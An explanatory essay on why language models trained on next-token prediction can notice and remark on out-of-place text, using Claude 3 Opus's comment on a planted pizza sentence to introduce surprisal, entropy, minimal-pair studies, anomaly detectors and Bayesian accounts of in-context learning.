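# How language models trained on next-token prediction detect and comment on anomalous text

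## How language models are trained, and the pizza sentence that one of them flagged

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to each possible next piece of it. Developers make one by training a neural network to predict each next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models with further training. When a document contains a stray sentence or a question makes no sense, these assistants sometimes point out the problem, even when nobody has asked them to look for one. Predicting text does not obviously call for this behavior.

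### The pizza sentence

A well-known case comes from *The Claude 3 Model Family*, the technical report that the AI company Anthropic published with its Claude 3 models in March 2024. The testers used a "needle in a haystack" test to measure how well the models could find one fact in a very long text. They put one sentence, the needle, into a large collection of unrelated documents, then asked a question that the needle answers. For each prompt, they drew one of 30 pairs of needle and question. The haystack was either a collection of essays by the programmer and investor Paul Graham or a mix of Wikipedia articles and legal, financial and medical documents. The testers varied the position of the needle and the amount of text, up to about 200,000 words and parts of words. Claude 3 Opus, the largest model in the family, found the needle 99.4% of the time on average.

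In one run, the question was about pizza toppings. The needle was a sentence that named figs, prosciutto and goat cheese as the best combination, according to an "International Pizza Connoisseurs Association". Opus quoted the sentence, as the test required, then added that it was "very out of place" among documents on programming languages, startups and finding work you love. It wrote that it suspected someone had inserted the sentence "as a joke or to test if I was paying attention", and that the documents contained nothing else about pizza toppings.

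The testers supplied the first line of Opus's reply, "Here is the most relevant sentence in the documents:", because models refuse less often when the answer already begins that way. (Researchers call text supplied at the start of a model's answer a *prefill*.) This line steers the model towards quoting a sentence but doesn't hint that the sentence might be odd, so Opus added the comment itself. This single example shows that a model can make such remarks, but not how often. Anthropic reported only that Opus made them "in certain instances" and gave no count.

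Chroma, a company that makes database software for AI applications, describes finding the needle as simple lexical retrieval. That seems right here, because only the needle shares the words "pizza" and "topping" with the question, and a program could find it in the documents by matching those words. To call the sentence out of place, Opus had to compare it with the surrounding text, which the task did not require.

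Anthropic's previous model, Claude 2.1, had handled out-of-place text less helpfully. *Long context prompting for Claude 2.1* examines why it did badly on a needle test by Gregory Kamradt in November 2023. The haystack was again Graham's essays, and the needle was a sentence calling eating a sandwich in Dolores Park the best thing to do in San Francisco. When asked about the best thing to do there, Claude 2.1 often answered that the essays gave no definitive answer. Anthropic then tested it on a sentence Graham had written himself, about what he did a few hours before Yahoo announced that it was buying his company. Claude 2.1 answered correctly wherever the essay appeared in the 200,000-token context. Anthropic concluded that the model had struggled with the San Francisco sentence because the sentence did not belong in the essays.

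The fix was the same kind of prefill. The extra line went at the end of the prompt, as the assistant's first words, and raised the score from 27% to 98% (Willison, 2023). So Claude 2.1 could already retrieve the sentence but was reluctant to rely on it. Anthropic believes the reluctance came from training meant to stop the model from making claims that a document does not support. This explanation is a guess, and the comparison rests on one natural sentence. But the result suggests that a misplaced sentence was changing what a Claude model wrote some months before Opus remarked on one.

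The pizza reply became famous when Alex Albert, a prompt engineer at Anthropic, posted it on X and credited the model with "meta-awareness". VentureBeat, which reprinted the post, cautioned that Opus might simply have learned about needle tests from its training data. The timing slightly weakens this explanation, because the public web text in Claude 3's training data ends in August 2023, three months before Kamradt tested Claude 2.1. But Anthropic also trained on non-public data, and Opus could have produced a remark about tests without having read about this one. People were planting trick items in questionnaires to catch inattentive readers long before anyone tested language models in a similar way.

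Chris Russell of the Oxford Internet Institute addressed the two parts of the remark separately in an interview for Live Science's *Claude 3 Opus has stunned AI researchers with its intellect and 'self-awareness'*. He expected language models to become very good at spotting out-of-context text, since the problem is clean and well specified. He was less impressed by the model's suspicion that it was being tested. Asking whether something is a test "is exactly the kind of thing a person would say", so a system trained to copy human text would produce it without needing self-awareness.

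Russell may well be right about self-awareness, but his account leaves the more basic matter standing. He grants that the remark came in the right context. A model that merely had the phrase in stock could have produced it about any sentence in the haystack, and Opus produced it about the one sentence that a tester had planted. Something in the computation distinguished that sentence from the rest. (Later models voice such suspicions far more readily: Nolan (2025), in *I think you’re testing me*, reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognises a test.)

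### What the network computes

The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes how a language model responds to a user's question. Software first cuts the text into *tokens*, each a word or part of a word. It then replaces each token with a list of numbers, typically 768 or 1,024 in the textbook's example. The network uses these lists to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again, repeating this until the model produces a special end marker. Opus wrote everything it said about pizza this way, one token at a time, and could not go back and revise.

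In between, the network has *layers*, each of which computes new numbers from those in the layer below. Most current models are transformers, in which each token has its own column of layers. The list of numbers for one token at one layer is called a *hidden state*, or activation.

*Attention* lets the network relate "pizza" to "startups", which it couldn't do if each column worked alone. When the network computes a token's hidden state at one layer, it draws on the hidden states of other tokens at the layer below, giving some more weight than others. Course slides from Rose-Hulman (2024), an engineering college, give the example of a sentence in which "it" refers to "animal". At layer 6, the computation for "it" draws heavily on the layer-5 state for "animal". A later set from Rose-Hulman (2025) describes attention as moving information from one token's stream of numbers into another's.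 The other main component of a layer works on one token at a time.

Attention in these models draws only on text up to the current position, so the hidden states for the pizza sentence could reflect the essays before it but not those after it. Opus began its reply after the last document, so the states behind its answer could draw on the whole haystack, including the needle. That is enough access to write, truthfully, that no other passage mentions pizza toppings, but the network must learn through training to make that comparison.

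### The training signal, surprisal and entropy

Jurafsky and Martin use a toy vocabulary of four words to show how a network computes probabilities. After "So long and thanks for", the network gives each word a raw score. A function called softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, so the probabilities add up to 1. The word "all" has a score of 1.2, so its probability is 3.32 / 7.49 = 0.44.

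| Next word | Raw score | Probability *p* | Surprisal −ln *p* | *p* × surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.44 | 0.82 | 0.36 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.33 | 1.11 | 0.37 |
| your | 0.1 | 0.15 | 1.90 | 0.28 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.08 | 2.53 | 0.20 |

Training compares these probabilities with the token that came next. The penalty, or *cross-entropy loss*, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. The loss is 0.82 if the text continues with "all" and 2.53 if it continues with "that". The training program averages the loss over every position in the text, adjusts the network's internal settings slightly to lower that average, then repeats the process on more text. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta, has 405 billion such settings and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens.

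During training on next-token prediction, the model bases each prediction on the real text so far, regardless of what it predicted earlier. So it is always working on text that somebody else wrote, and the loss depends on how well it uses that text to predict the next token.

Outside training, the same quantity goes by the name *surprisal*:

S = −ln *p*

where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that then appeared. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A token that the model considered certain has a surprisal of zero, and the number grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. In the table, "that" comes out at −ln 0.08 = 2.53 nats.

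Surprisal belongs to a token that has already appeared. *Entropy* describes the model's position just before. It is the surprisal the model should expect on average, with each possible token weighted by its probability:

H = −Σ *p* ln *p*

Adding up the last column for the four words gives an entropy of 0.36 + 0.37 + 0.28 + 0.20 = 1.21 nats. If the model had given all four words an equal probability, the entropy would have been ln 4, or 1.39 nats, the maximum for four words. If it had given one word a probability of 1, the entropy would have been zero.

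Opus may have flagged the pizza sentence because its surprisal was high, but that would not fully explain its comment. The loss is a number that the training program uses to adjust the network. The loop that generates a reply doesn't pass that number back to the model, and the formula for the loss doesn't explain how the model produced an English sentence about jokes and tests.

### Base models and post-training

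A model trained only to predict the next token in a large body of text is a *base model*. Base models have learned a great deal but make poor assistants. Jurafsky and Martin give an example from early work on OpenAI's GPT models. The prompt asked for a French translation of "The small dog", and the model continued with "The small dog crossed the road", which is a good continuation but doesn't answer the request.

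*Post-training* turns a base model into an assistant. Jurafsky and Martin divide it into three stages:

- In **instruction tuning**, the model trains on tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions with suitable responses. It still learns by predicting tokens, but only the tokens of the response count.
- In **preference alignment**, people or other models compare two responses to the same prompt, and training makes the preferred one more likely.
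- In **reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards**, the model earns a reward when an automatic check finds its answer correct, e.g. on a mathematics problem.

Preference alignment is most relevant to the pizza case because it can reward one way of handling an odd input over another. The textbook adapts an example from a public dataset that asks whether ketchup counts as a smoothie, given that tomatoes count as fruit. The rejected answer is a plain "Yes." The preferred answer begins with an admission of ignorance and then makes a false claim about bottled foods. The lesson from such a comparison can be muddled, but training on many of them gives a model feedback on whether to play along with a strange question, which next-token prediction on web pages never provides directly.

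### The puzzle as an argument

The pizza reply looks surprising because of a line of reasoning that usually stays implicit:

1. The model's training taught it only to predict what comes next.
2. Judging text already on the page is not predicting what comes next.
3. So the model should have no ability to judge text already on the page.

Many people hold something like the first premise. In *Self-aware LLMs?*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, the writer generally sides with those who see current models as "spicy autocomplete". The dispute over such labels is about much more than this one ability.

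Premise 1 is false of Opus because it omits post-training. Anthropic trained the Claude 3 models on word prediction, then on human feedback, and then with a method it calls Constitutional AI, which applies reinforcement learning based on a written list of principles. Instruction tuning might still count as prediction, since the model learns to predict the tokens of a response, but training on preferences can't, because no existing text determines the right next token.

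A defender of the argument can limit it to base models, which have had no post-training. Premise 1 is true of them by definition, and the pizza reply is not a counterexample because it came from a post-trained model. But post-training would then have to supply the whole ability to tell that a sentence doesn't belong, not just the habit of mentioning it. Researchers can check whether it does by looking for that ability in base models.

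Taken literally, premise 2 is true, because "is this sentence out of place?" and "what is the next token?" are different questions. But then the conclusion doesn't follow, because a system may need to answer one question to do well on another. The argument works only if a network can predict text well without judging the text so far, which is an unstated assumption in premise 2.

The assumption isn't obviously right. One of the textbook's examples is the sentence "With roses, dahlias, and peonies, I was surrounded by flowers". To give "flowers" a high probability, a network has to use the three flower names earlier in the sentence. That is a modest sort of judgement about text already on the page, and the loss rewards it. It doesn't follow that the loss also rewards judging that a sentence doesn't belong. But just after the pizza sentence, in the middle of an essay about startups, a good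 predictor has to estimate how likely the essay is to continue about pizza or return to startups. It's not clear how it could do that without treating the sentence as some kind of interruption.

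## Improbable text and anomalous text

A predictor that treats a sentence as an interruption needs some sign that an interruption has begun. The obvious candidate is improbability. Opus presumably gave low probabilities to many of the tokens about figs and goat cheese. But plenty of ordinary text is improbable too, and some anomalous text is highly probable. (Text is *anomalous* if it doesn't fit its context by some standard, such as grammar, fact or topic.)

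### Excess surprisal

Suppose a text lists random digits. A good model gives each digit a probability of 0.1, so whichever digit comes next has a surprisal of −ln 0.1 = 2.30 nats. The entropy at that point is also 2.30 nats, so the digit is exactly as surprising as the model's probabilities implied, and nothing odd has happened.

Suppose the text reads "The capital of France is banana". A hypothetical model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.95, five other tokens about 0.01 each, and "banana" one in a million. The surprisal of "banana" is 13.82 nats, but the entropy of the model's prediction is only 0.28 nats.

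Subtracting the entropy from the surprisal gives the *excess surprisal*:

E = S − H = −ln *p* − H

Excess surprisal averages zero when the model's probabilities are accurate. A large positive value means that the token was much less likely than a typical token drawn from the model's predictions. The table shows five worked examples with invented probabilities.

| Text so far | Next token | *p* | Surprisal | Entropy | Excess | Anomalous? |
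|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A list of random digits | 7 | 0.1 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 0 | No |
| The capital of France is | Paris | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.28 | −0.23 | No |
| The capital of France is | banana | 0.000001 | 13.82 | 0.28 | 13.54 | Yes |
| "florp dax wug" fifty times, then "florp dax" | wug | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.10 | −0.09 | Yes |
| Elvis Presley was born in the city of | Tupelo | 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.79 | 6.12 | No |

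Excess surprisal handles the digits correctly, but it fails on the last two rows.

The "florp" text is nonsense, and repetition makes it predictable but no more meaningful. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2026) reviews evidence that well-trained transformers give probabilities near one to word sequences that have already appeared in the same text. So text can be anomalous without being improbable.

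High excess surprisal isn't sufficient for text to be anomalous either. Elvis Presley was born in Tupelo, but the invented model in the table hasn't learned this fact and assigns 0.90 to Memphis, so "Tupelo" has high excess surprisal. A model that had learned the fact would give "Tupelo" a high probability. Oh and Linzen report that names like this one are much less surprising to language models than to human readers, and that the gap is wider for larger models. Whether a rare fact counts as improbable therefore depends on which model computes the probability.

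### Kinds of anomaly

Text can fail to fit in several ways, and each involves a different standard.

| Kind | Example | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Ungrammatical | "The moon emerge" | Rules of the language |
| Semantically ill-fitting | "chilling a drink using yesterday" | What sort of thing a word can apply to |
| Physically impossible | "chilling a drink using fire" | Laws of nature |
| Merely unlikely | "chilling a drink using snow" | What usually happens |
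| False | "The capital of France is Tokyo" | The facts |
| Off-topic | A pizza sentence in an essay about startups | The subject of the surrounding text |
| From another author | Text-message slang in a legal contract | The style of the surrounding text |

The drink examples come from Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Shades of Zero*, who call the "yesterday" kind *inconceivable*.

These kinds can easily occur separately. The pizza sentence was grammatical and described something possible, and its only fault was that it was in the wrong place. Noam Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical but meaningless. It was improbable when he published it in 1957, but linguists have quoted it so often that a modern model can probably complete it easily. A popular myth is false but may still be the most likely way to finish a sentence.

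The last example illustrates a general problem with next-token prediction, which rewards a model for matching text even though text is a skewed sample of the world. People breathe all day, for example, but seldom write about it. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) therefore defines plausibility by how likely an event is in the world, not by how likely its description is in text. A model trained on text has to infer how likely events are from how likely their descriptions are.

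### Minimal pairs

To test whether a model's probabilities respond to one kind of anomaly, researchers write a *minimal pair*, two sentences meant to differ in only one respect, one acceptable and one not. They then add up the log-probabilities of the tokens in each sentence and check whether the acceptable one has the higher total. The best-known collection, BLiMP (the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs), has 67,000 pairs across 67 datasets, according to *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (Katz, 2026).

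This test works on base models because the model doesn't have to answer a question. It may also be the better test for assistants. *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (Kauf, 2024) found that probabilities tracked plausibility more reliably than answers to direct questions did, in both base and instruction-tuned models.

Why should a comparison of probabilities reveal anything about grammar? Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, give a formal answer. In their account, a writer first has a message *m* to express, with probability P(*m*). The writer then either puts it into words correctly or makes a slip. Let ε be the chance of a slip and K the number of different slips available. Ignoring the rare case where a slip happens to produce another correct sentence, their equations give:

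- P(correct sentence) ≈ P(*m*) × (1 − ε)
- P(sentence with one particular slip) ≈ P(*m*) × ε × (1 − ε) / K

Dividing the first probability by the second gives K/ε. The probability of the message cancels, so the ratio depends only on the grammatical error. If writers slip once in 100 sentences (ε = 0.01) and there are 100 possible slips (K = 100), the correct sentence is 10,000 times as probable as the one with the error, a difference of 9.2 nats in log probability.

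The cancellation requires both sentences to express the same message. GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, gives a higher surprisal to "The moons emerge" than to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge". People mostly write about one moon, and the improbable message outweighs the correct grammar, so this result doesn't show that GPT-2 lacks the rule for subject-verb agreement.

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues tested the account on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. On the English minimal pairs, GPT-2 and the much larger Llama-3-70B preferred the grammatical sentence about 80% of the time. The researchers then pooled the sentences, ignoring the pairing, and measured how well probability separated the grammatical ones from the rest. Their measure, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one, so guessing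 gives 0.5. No model exceeded 0.75, even after corrections for sentence length and word frequency.

Evelina Leivada and colleagues had already argued that such overlap counts against the models, since people can judge a sentence without seeing a matched partner. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues reply that their account predicts the overlap, because unmatched sentences carry messages of very different probability. They seem right that the overlap doesn't show ignorance of grammar. But Leivada's point still matters for a model that comments on a document. Opus saw one pizza sentence with no matched control, so if it detected the problem from probabilities, it needed something better than a fixed cut-off for sentence probability.

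### Impossible and unlikely events

Language models can detect grammatical errors more easily than anomalous events, because correct sentences greatly outnumber errors in most text. Writers describe impossible events in fiction and leave out much of ordinary life, so how often an event appears in text can differ from how often it happens.

Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022), in *Event knowledge in large language models*, used 1,215 minimal pairs to test whether models give higher probability to plausible events. In their main dataset, they swapped the two participants in a sentence, so both versions contain the same words. Some swaps produce an event that is impossible in ordinary circumstances ("The laptop bought the teacher"), while others produce one that is only unlikely ("The boy tutored the nanny"). They compared the results from five models trained only to predict words with human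 ratings.

| | Plausible vs impossible | Plausible vs unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| MPT (30 billion parameters) | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| GPT-J | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| GPT-2 | 0.95 | 0.74 |

Because the words are identical, a model has to use who did what to whom to score well. The fact that teachers and laptops occur together isn't enough. The weaker scores in the right-hand column improved with model size, but even MPT, the largest model, stayed well below the human raters.

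Hu, Sosa and Ullman looked for finer distinctions among events that never happen. They wrote 70 items like the drink example, each with a probable, improbable, impossible and inconceivable ending. When 149 people sorted the phrases into the four categories, they agreed with the researchers on 96% of the probable endings, 55% of the improbable, 63% of the impossible and 83% of the inconceivable. Another 50 people rated the likelihood of each event from 0 to 100. Impossible events averaged 5.0 and inconceivable ones 4.2, a difference that was not statistically significant. So people can tell the two categories apart without rating one as less likely than the other.

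In five models, from the smallest GPT-2 to Llama-3-70B, average surprisal rose from probable to improbable to impossible to inconceivable endings. Word counts alone are unlikely to explain this. The inconceivable endings were the more frequent phrases in a large corpus, which should have lowered their surprisal, and a model based purely on counts of word sequences in 2.6 trillion tokens failed to separate the four categories. In another model, OLMo-7B, the gap between improbable and impossible emerged later in training than the gap between impossible and inconceivable.

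These are averages over items in which the sensible ending is also the typical one. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) separates sensible from typical. It tests dozens of base models, with up to 14 billion parameters, on 154 English sentence pairs per comparison. One item begins "The cure for the disease was discovered by the". The possible ending is either typical ("doctor") or strange ("guest"), and the impossible ending is either related to the topic ("medication") or unrelated ("stamp"). Each score is the share of pairs in which a model preferred the possible event.

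| Possible vs impossible ending | Llama 3.1 8B | Range over all models |
|---|---|---|
| doctor vs stamp | 1.00 | 0.96–1.00 |
| doctor vs medication | 0.98 | 0.86–0.98 |
| guest vs stamp | 0.79 | 0.68–0.85 |
| guest vs medication | 0.31 | 0.17–0.43 |

Every model scored below chance on the hardest pairs. Larger models did no better, and scores on these pairs stayed at or below chance throughout training across the Pythia family, which ranges from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Michaelov and colleagues found the same pattern in Mandarin and concluded that the models rely partly on whether a word is related to its context.

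That conclusion seems fair, but it's less damaging than it looks. A careless writer may be more likely to produce "discovered by the medication" than "discovered by the guest", because the first is a small slip from something people often say. If so, the models could assign accurate probabilities to the text and still be able to distinguish the impossible event from the possible one, and the mistake would be using probability to measure possibility.

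Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, tested this by looking at hidden states. They ran pairs of sentences through a model, such as one about baking a cake inside an oven and one about baking it inside a freezer, and took the hidden state at each sentence's final full stop. They then subtracted one state from the other and averaged the differences over many pairs to get a direction in the space of hidden states. They classified a new pair by checking which sentence lay further along that direction. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, these directions matched or beat sentence probability on three other datasets. One of these was the source of Michaelov and colleagues' English sentences, and the advantage held on the deliberately misleading pairs.

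Individual cases show the gap. Only 5% of people said that someone could clean a cloud. A simple statistical model fitted to the directions in Google's Gemma-2-9B predicted 9%, while one fitted to Gemma's sentence probabilities predicted 57%. Again, only 5% of people said that someone could stay awake for five years, and the two models predicted 25% and 60%. The same Gemma model had the lowest score of all, 0.17, on the guest-and-medication pairs.

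The comparison isn't quite even, because the researchers used labelled examples to find the directions, while sentence probability needs no labels. But labels can't add information to the hidden states, so the model's computation still seems to distinguish impossible from unlikely events better than its output probabilities do.

### Attempts to improve on surprisal

Surprisal can be high for text that isn't anomalous, which is a problem for engineers who want to use it to find errors. *Oddballness* (Graliński, Staruch and Jurkiewicz, 2024) illustrates this with the card game bridge, where any particular deal has a probability of about 1 in 5.36 × 10²⁸, but people aren't surprised by every deal. Similarly, a model should give a low probability to every name that could fill the gap in "I was born in …, a small village", even though none of them would be odd. In "I was born in New … City", however,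 any word other than "York" is odd.

Their measure adds up how far each alternative's probability exceeds that of the token that appeared:

ξ(*pᵢ*) = Σⱼ max(0, *pⱼ* − *pᵢ*)

The oddballness score runs from 0 to 1. If all outcomes are equally likely, it's 0 whichever one occurs. If one outcome has a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.01, the rare one scores 0.98. In the table of invented cases, the random digit scores 0 and "banana" scores almost 1. But the repeated nonsense also scores 0, and "Tupelo" scores 0.90. Oddballness corrects for the same problem as excess surprisal, so it fails in the same two cases.

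The practical gains are modest. Graliński and colleagues looked for errors in essays by learners of English, using F0.5, a score out of 100 that penalises false alarms more heavily than missed errors. With GPT2-XL, replacing probability with oddballness raised the score from 38.9 to 40.5, and combining two models raised it to 43.2. The best system they compared that was trained on labelled errors reached 72.9. A bigger model didn't help here either, since the smallest GPT-2 beat the far larger Mistral 7B.

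Newer detectors largely abandon next-token probability. TokenCore stores the hidden states of words from a collection of normal documents, then scores each new word by its distance from the nearest stored example. In *DiFA*, Qian, Weng and colleagues (2026) describe TokenCore as the first detector built to locate anomalous words in general, but argue that a single distance doesn't work for every kind of anomaly, because hidden states tend to smooth over surface faults such as "gr8t" or a doubled "the".

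DiFA therefore computes two scores. For form, it describes each word by 16 numbers, including its length, its share of digits and its similarity to its neighbours, and measures how far they lie from the normal range. For meaning, it trains a network to reconstruct the hidden states of normal text, and treats both poor reconstruction and disagreement between two networks as signs of an anomaly. It then puts the two scores on a common scale and combines them. Qian and colleagues report better results than earlier methods, both for single words and for whole documents.

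Both detectors need a collection of normal documents, and the choice of collection determines what counts as anomalous. A sentence about prosciutto, for example, is normal in a set of recipes. Opus had no designated collection, so it had to use the essays in its prompt.

### Surprisal as an explanation

A misspelling, a false date and a change of topic could each have a surprisal of 9 nats, so nobody could tell them apart from that number alone. Opus's comment described the pizza sentence as off-topic rather than false or badly written, so Opus must have used more than the sentence's surprisal. Minimal pairs can show why a sentence has a low probability, but only because a researcher has chosen the second sentence to isolate the reason.

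Human judgements of oddness also depend on why someone would mention something. In some contexts, people expect to hear something noteworthy, so a normally implausible word becomes more expected. *Unpredictable But Expected* (2026) tested whether model surprisal shows the same reversal and found that surprisal did not do so consistently, either at the word itself or at the words after it.

A more basic objection comes from psycholinguistics, where "surprisal theory" holds that a word is harder to read in proportion to its surprisal. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (Cotterell, 2026) argues that, under mild conditions, for any pattern of reading difficulty there is a language model that fits it. The theory therefore rules nothing out unless there are independent reasons for choosing a particular model. Surprisal theory is about people, but a similar worry applies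 to the pizza reply. Saying that Opus flagged the sentence because its surprisal was high doesn't explain why Opus gave it a low probability.

Models that assign similar probabilities to text may arrive at them differently. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-2 with Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, on human completions of 3,085 sentence fragments. The two models' final probabilities correlated at 0.92. The researchers then converted the hidden states at each earlier layer into a provisional guess at the next word. Pythia's early guesses were mostly strings of brackets and punctuation, and its probabilities for the human completions rose gradually from layer to layer. GPT-2's guesses were mostly real words from the start, and its probabilities changed sharply at the last layer.

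Some of this contrast may come from the conversion. GPT-2 uses the same table of numbers to turn tokens into hidden states and hidden states back into tokens. Pythia uses a separate table for each step, so the conversion may garble useful information in its early states. Even so, two models can give nearly the same surprisals and organise their hidden states quite differently.

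## Why predicting text teaches a model what kind of text it is reading

Predicting what comes next often depends on judging the text already on the page, though Premise 2 of the puzzle treated the two as separate. The next words in a document depend on facts it may never state, such as its topic, author and genre, how reliable it is, and whether the last sentence was a typo, a joke or a paste from elsewhere. Statisticians call such hidden facts *latent variables*. Nobody labels them in the training text, but a model that estimates them well has a lower loss, so next-token training rewards good estimates.

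### What a source tells a predictor

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) notes that a meme, a biography, an interview and a financial report could all contain the same sentence about Apple's Tim Cook and then continue very differently. A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained with each document's web address in front of its text, matched a normally trained one while using 33% less data. Tests with scrambled addresses indicated that the addresses helped mainly by grouping documents from the same source.

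*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that web addresses lowered the training loss from the start, while labels for topic, format or quality did not. Perhaps broad topic labels didn't help because the first few lines of a document usually reveal its topic. Fine-grained quality labels can speed up training, however, according to *Beyond URLs* (2025).

Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that a model can also predict a document better by inferring the beliefs and goals of whoever probably wrote it. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) proposes that models group authors who share features, which helps them tell true statements from false ones. A web page with two false medical claims will probably contain a third, and a good predictor should give that claim a high probability because the page is unreliable.

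### A worked example

Suppose a model has read several pages of an essay about startups and then reads the pizza sentence. Either the essayist wrote it or somebody inserted it from another source. Bayes' rule gives the odds of insertion:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose, using invented numbers, that about one sentence in a thousand comes from somewhere else, so the prior odds of insertion are 1 to 1,000. The likelihood ratio compares how probable this exact sentence is under each explanation. Inserted text could be about anything, so the probability of this exact sentence is tiny even if somebody inserted it, say 10⁻³⁰. An essayist in the middle of an argument about startups is far less likely to write it, say 10⁻³⁶. The ratio is a million, and the posterior odds are 1/1,000 × 1,000,000, or 1,000 to 1 in favour of insertion.

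Now the model has to predict the next sentence. Suppose that after an insertion the text returns to startups 95% of the time, and that an essayist who has deliberately turned to pizza goes straight back only 10% of the time. The probability of a return to startups is then

0.999 × 0.95 + 0.001 × 0.10 = 0.949

A model that doesn't account for insertion would give a return to startups a probability of 0.10. If the essay returns to startups, the surprisal is 0.05 nats for the model that accounts for insertion and 2.30 for the one that doesn't. (This treats the choice of subject as a single token.) If the text continues about pizza, the model that accounts for insertion does worse, at 2.98 nats against 0.11, but that happens only about one time in 20. On average, accounting for insertion lowers surprisal by about 2 nats.

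The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is the difference between two surprisals. The sentence's surprisal is 82.9 nats if the essayist wrote it and 69.1 if somebody inserted it, a difference of 13.8 nats. Comparing the two avoids the problem with a fixed cut-off for sentence probability. A list of random digits is also extremely improbable, but it's about equally improbable whichever digits appear, so it doesn't favor an alternative explanation. The evidence also accumulates before the sentence ends. If the sentence has 25 tokens, each adds about 0.55 nats on average, and the odds of insertion pass 1 to 1 about halfway through.

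The answer depends on the prior probability of an insertion as well as on the sentence itself. If only one sentence in a billion were inserted, the same evidence would leave the odds at 1,000 to 1 against insertion, and the model should conclude that the essayist wrote the odd remark about figs.

Real text allows many more than two explanations, and each leads to a different forecast.

| What happened | What tends to come next |
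|---|---|
| The writer mistyped a word | The sentence continues as if the word were correct |
| The writer made a joke | The writer builds on it or returns to the point |
| An advertisement landed in the middle of an article | The article resumes where it broke off |
| A forum user posted something baffling | Other users ask what it means |
| A tester planted the sentence | A question about it |

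### Comments on oddities are also text

Some of these continuations are comments on the oddity. Editors write "sic" after other people's misspellings, speakers correct themselves, and readers post puzzled replies. To predict such documents well, a model has to give these comments a higher probability where something has gone wrong than elsewhere. The formula for surprisal gives only a number, so it doesn't explain how a model learns to comment on mistakes in words. The model can learn this because the training text contains English sentences about mistakes, and the loss rewards the model for predicting them in the right places.

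*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Essential AI, 2025) provides direct evidence from base models. Essential AI tested snapshots of the OLMo-2 models taken during next-token training. They planted a small error in a worked solution so that it led to the wrong answer, added the word "Wait," and let the model continue. One snapshot, which had read 198 billion tokens, wrote "Wait, we forgot the cow!" and corrected its total to 8. On a set of school mathematics problems, such remarks and correct answers both became steadily more common with more training. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, classified which replies acknowledged an error. Compared with human labels, it was nearly always right when it flagged an acknowledgment, but it missed about a quarter to two fifths of them.

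The cue "Wait," makes a model more likely to remark on an error whether or not it has found one, because people often write a correction after that word. Without the cue, models still recovered from the planted errors more often as training went on, but mostly by reaching the right answer without mentioning the mistake. So a model can comment on an error without post-training, but it won't always mention an error it can work around.

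### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

The pizza calculation is a small case of a general theory. Give a language model the text "Albert Einstein was German", then "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", then "Marie Curie was", and it will probably continue with "Polish". Researchers call this *in-context learning*, because the model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its internal settings. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, propose that it happens because each training document has a hidden "concept", such as being a Wikipedia biography, which the model must infer to predict the document well. Their formula adds up the forecasts under every concept, weighted by how probable each is:

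P(output | prompt) = Σ P(output | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt)

With two concepts, "inserted" and "not inserted", this is the calculation that gave 0.949.

The proof tracks the weight of each wrong concept relative to the right one. After *n* examples this is roughly exp(*nr*), where *r* is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. If the log-likelihood of each example is 2 nats lower under a wrong concept than under the right one, then *r* = −2. After five examples the wrong concept's relative weight is e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000, and the right concept dominates the forecast.

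The prompt in this example is anomalous. Biographies usually move from nationality to occupation, so "Mahatma Gandhi" is unlikely to follow "German". Xie and colleagues prove that a predictor can still infer the concept as long as each example adds more evidence about it than the unnatural transitions remove. In principle, a predictor can therefore work out what a text is about even when the text joins unrelated passages.

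The proof assumes that the model fits its training data perfectly and that the data come from a mixture of simple random processes. In experiments on such artificial text, both transformers and an older type of network learned from examples in the prompt, and the hidden concepts in the training data were crucial to this. But larger models learned better from examples than smaller ones with the same training loss, which a theory about the data alone can't explain.

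Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, derive a similar conclusion with fewer assumptions. The lowest loss any model can reach at a given position is the entropy of the next token given everything before it. If the statistics of the text don't drift with position, this entropy never rises as the context grows. A model close to the minimum must therefore use the context wherever it helps. Earlier flips of a biased coin don't help once the model has learned the bias, but in a toy dataset where some sequences are about Harry Potter and others about Willy Wonka, a model predicts better if it works out which kind it is reading. The researchers calculated the lowest possible loss at each position for several artificial processes, and small transformers approached those values during training.

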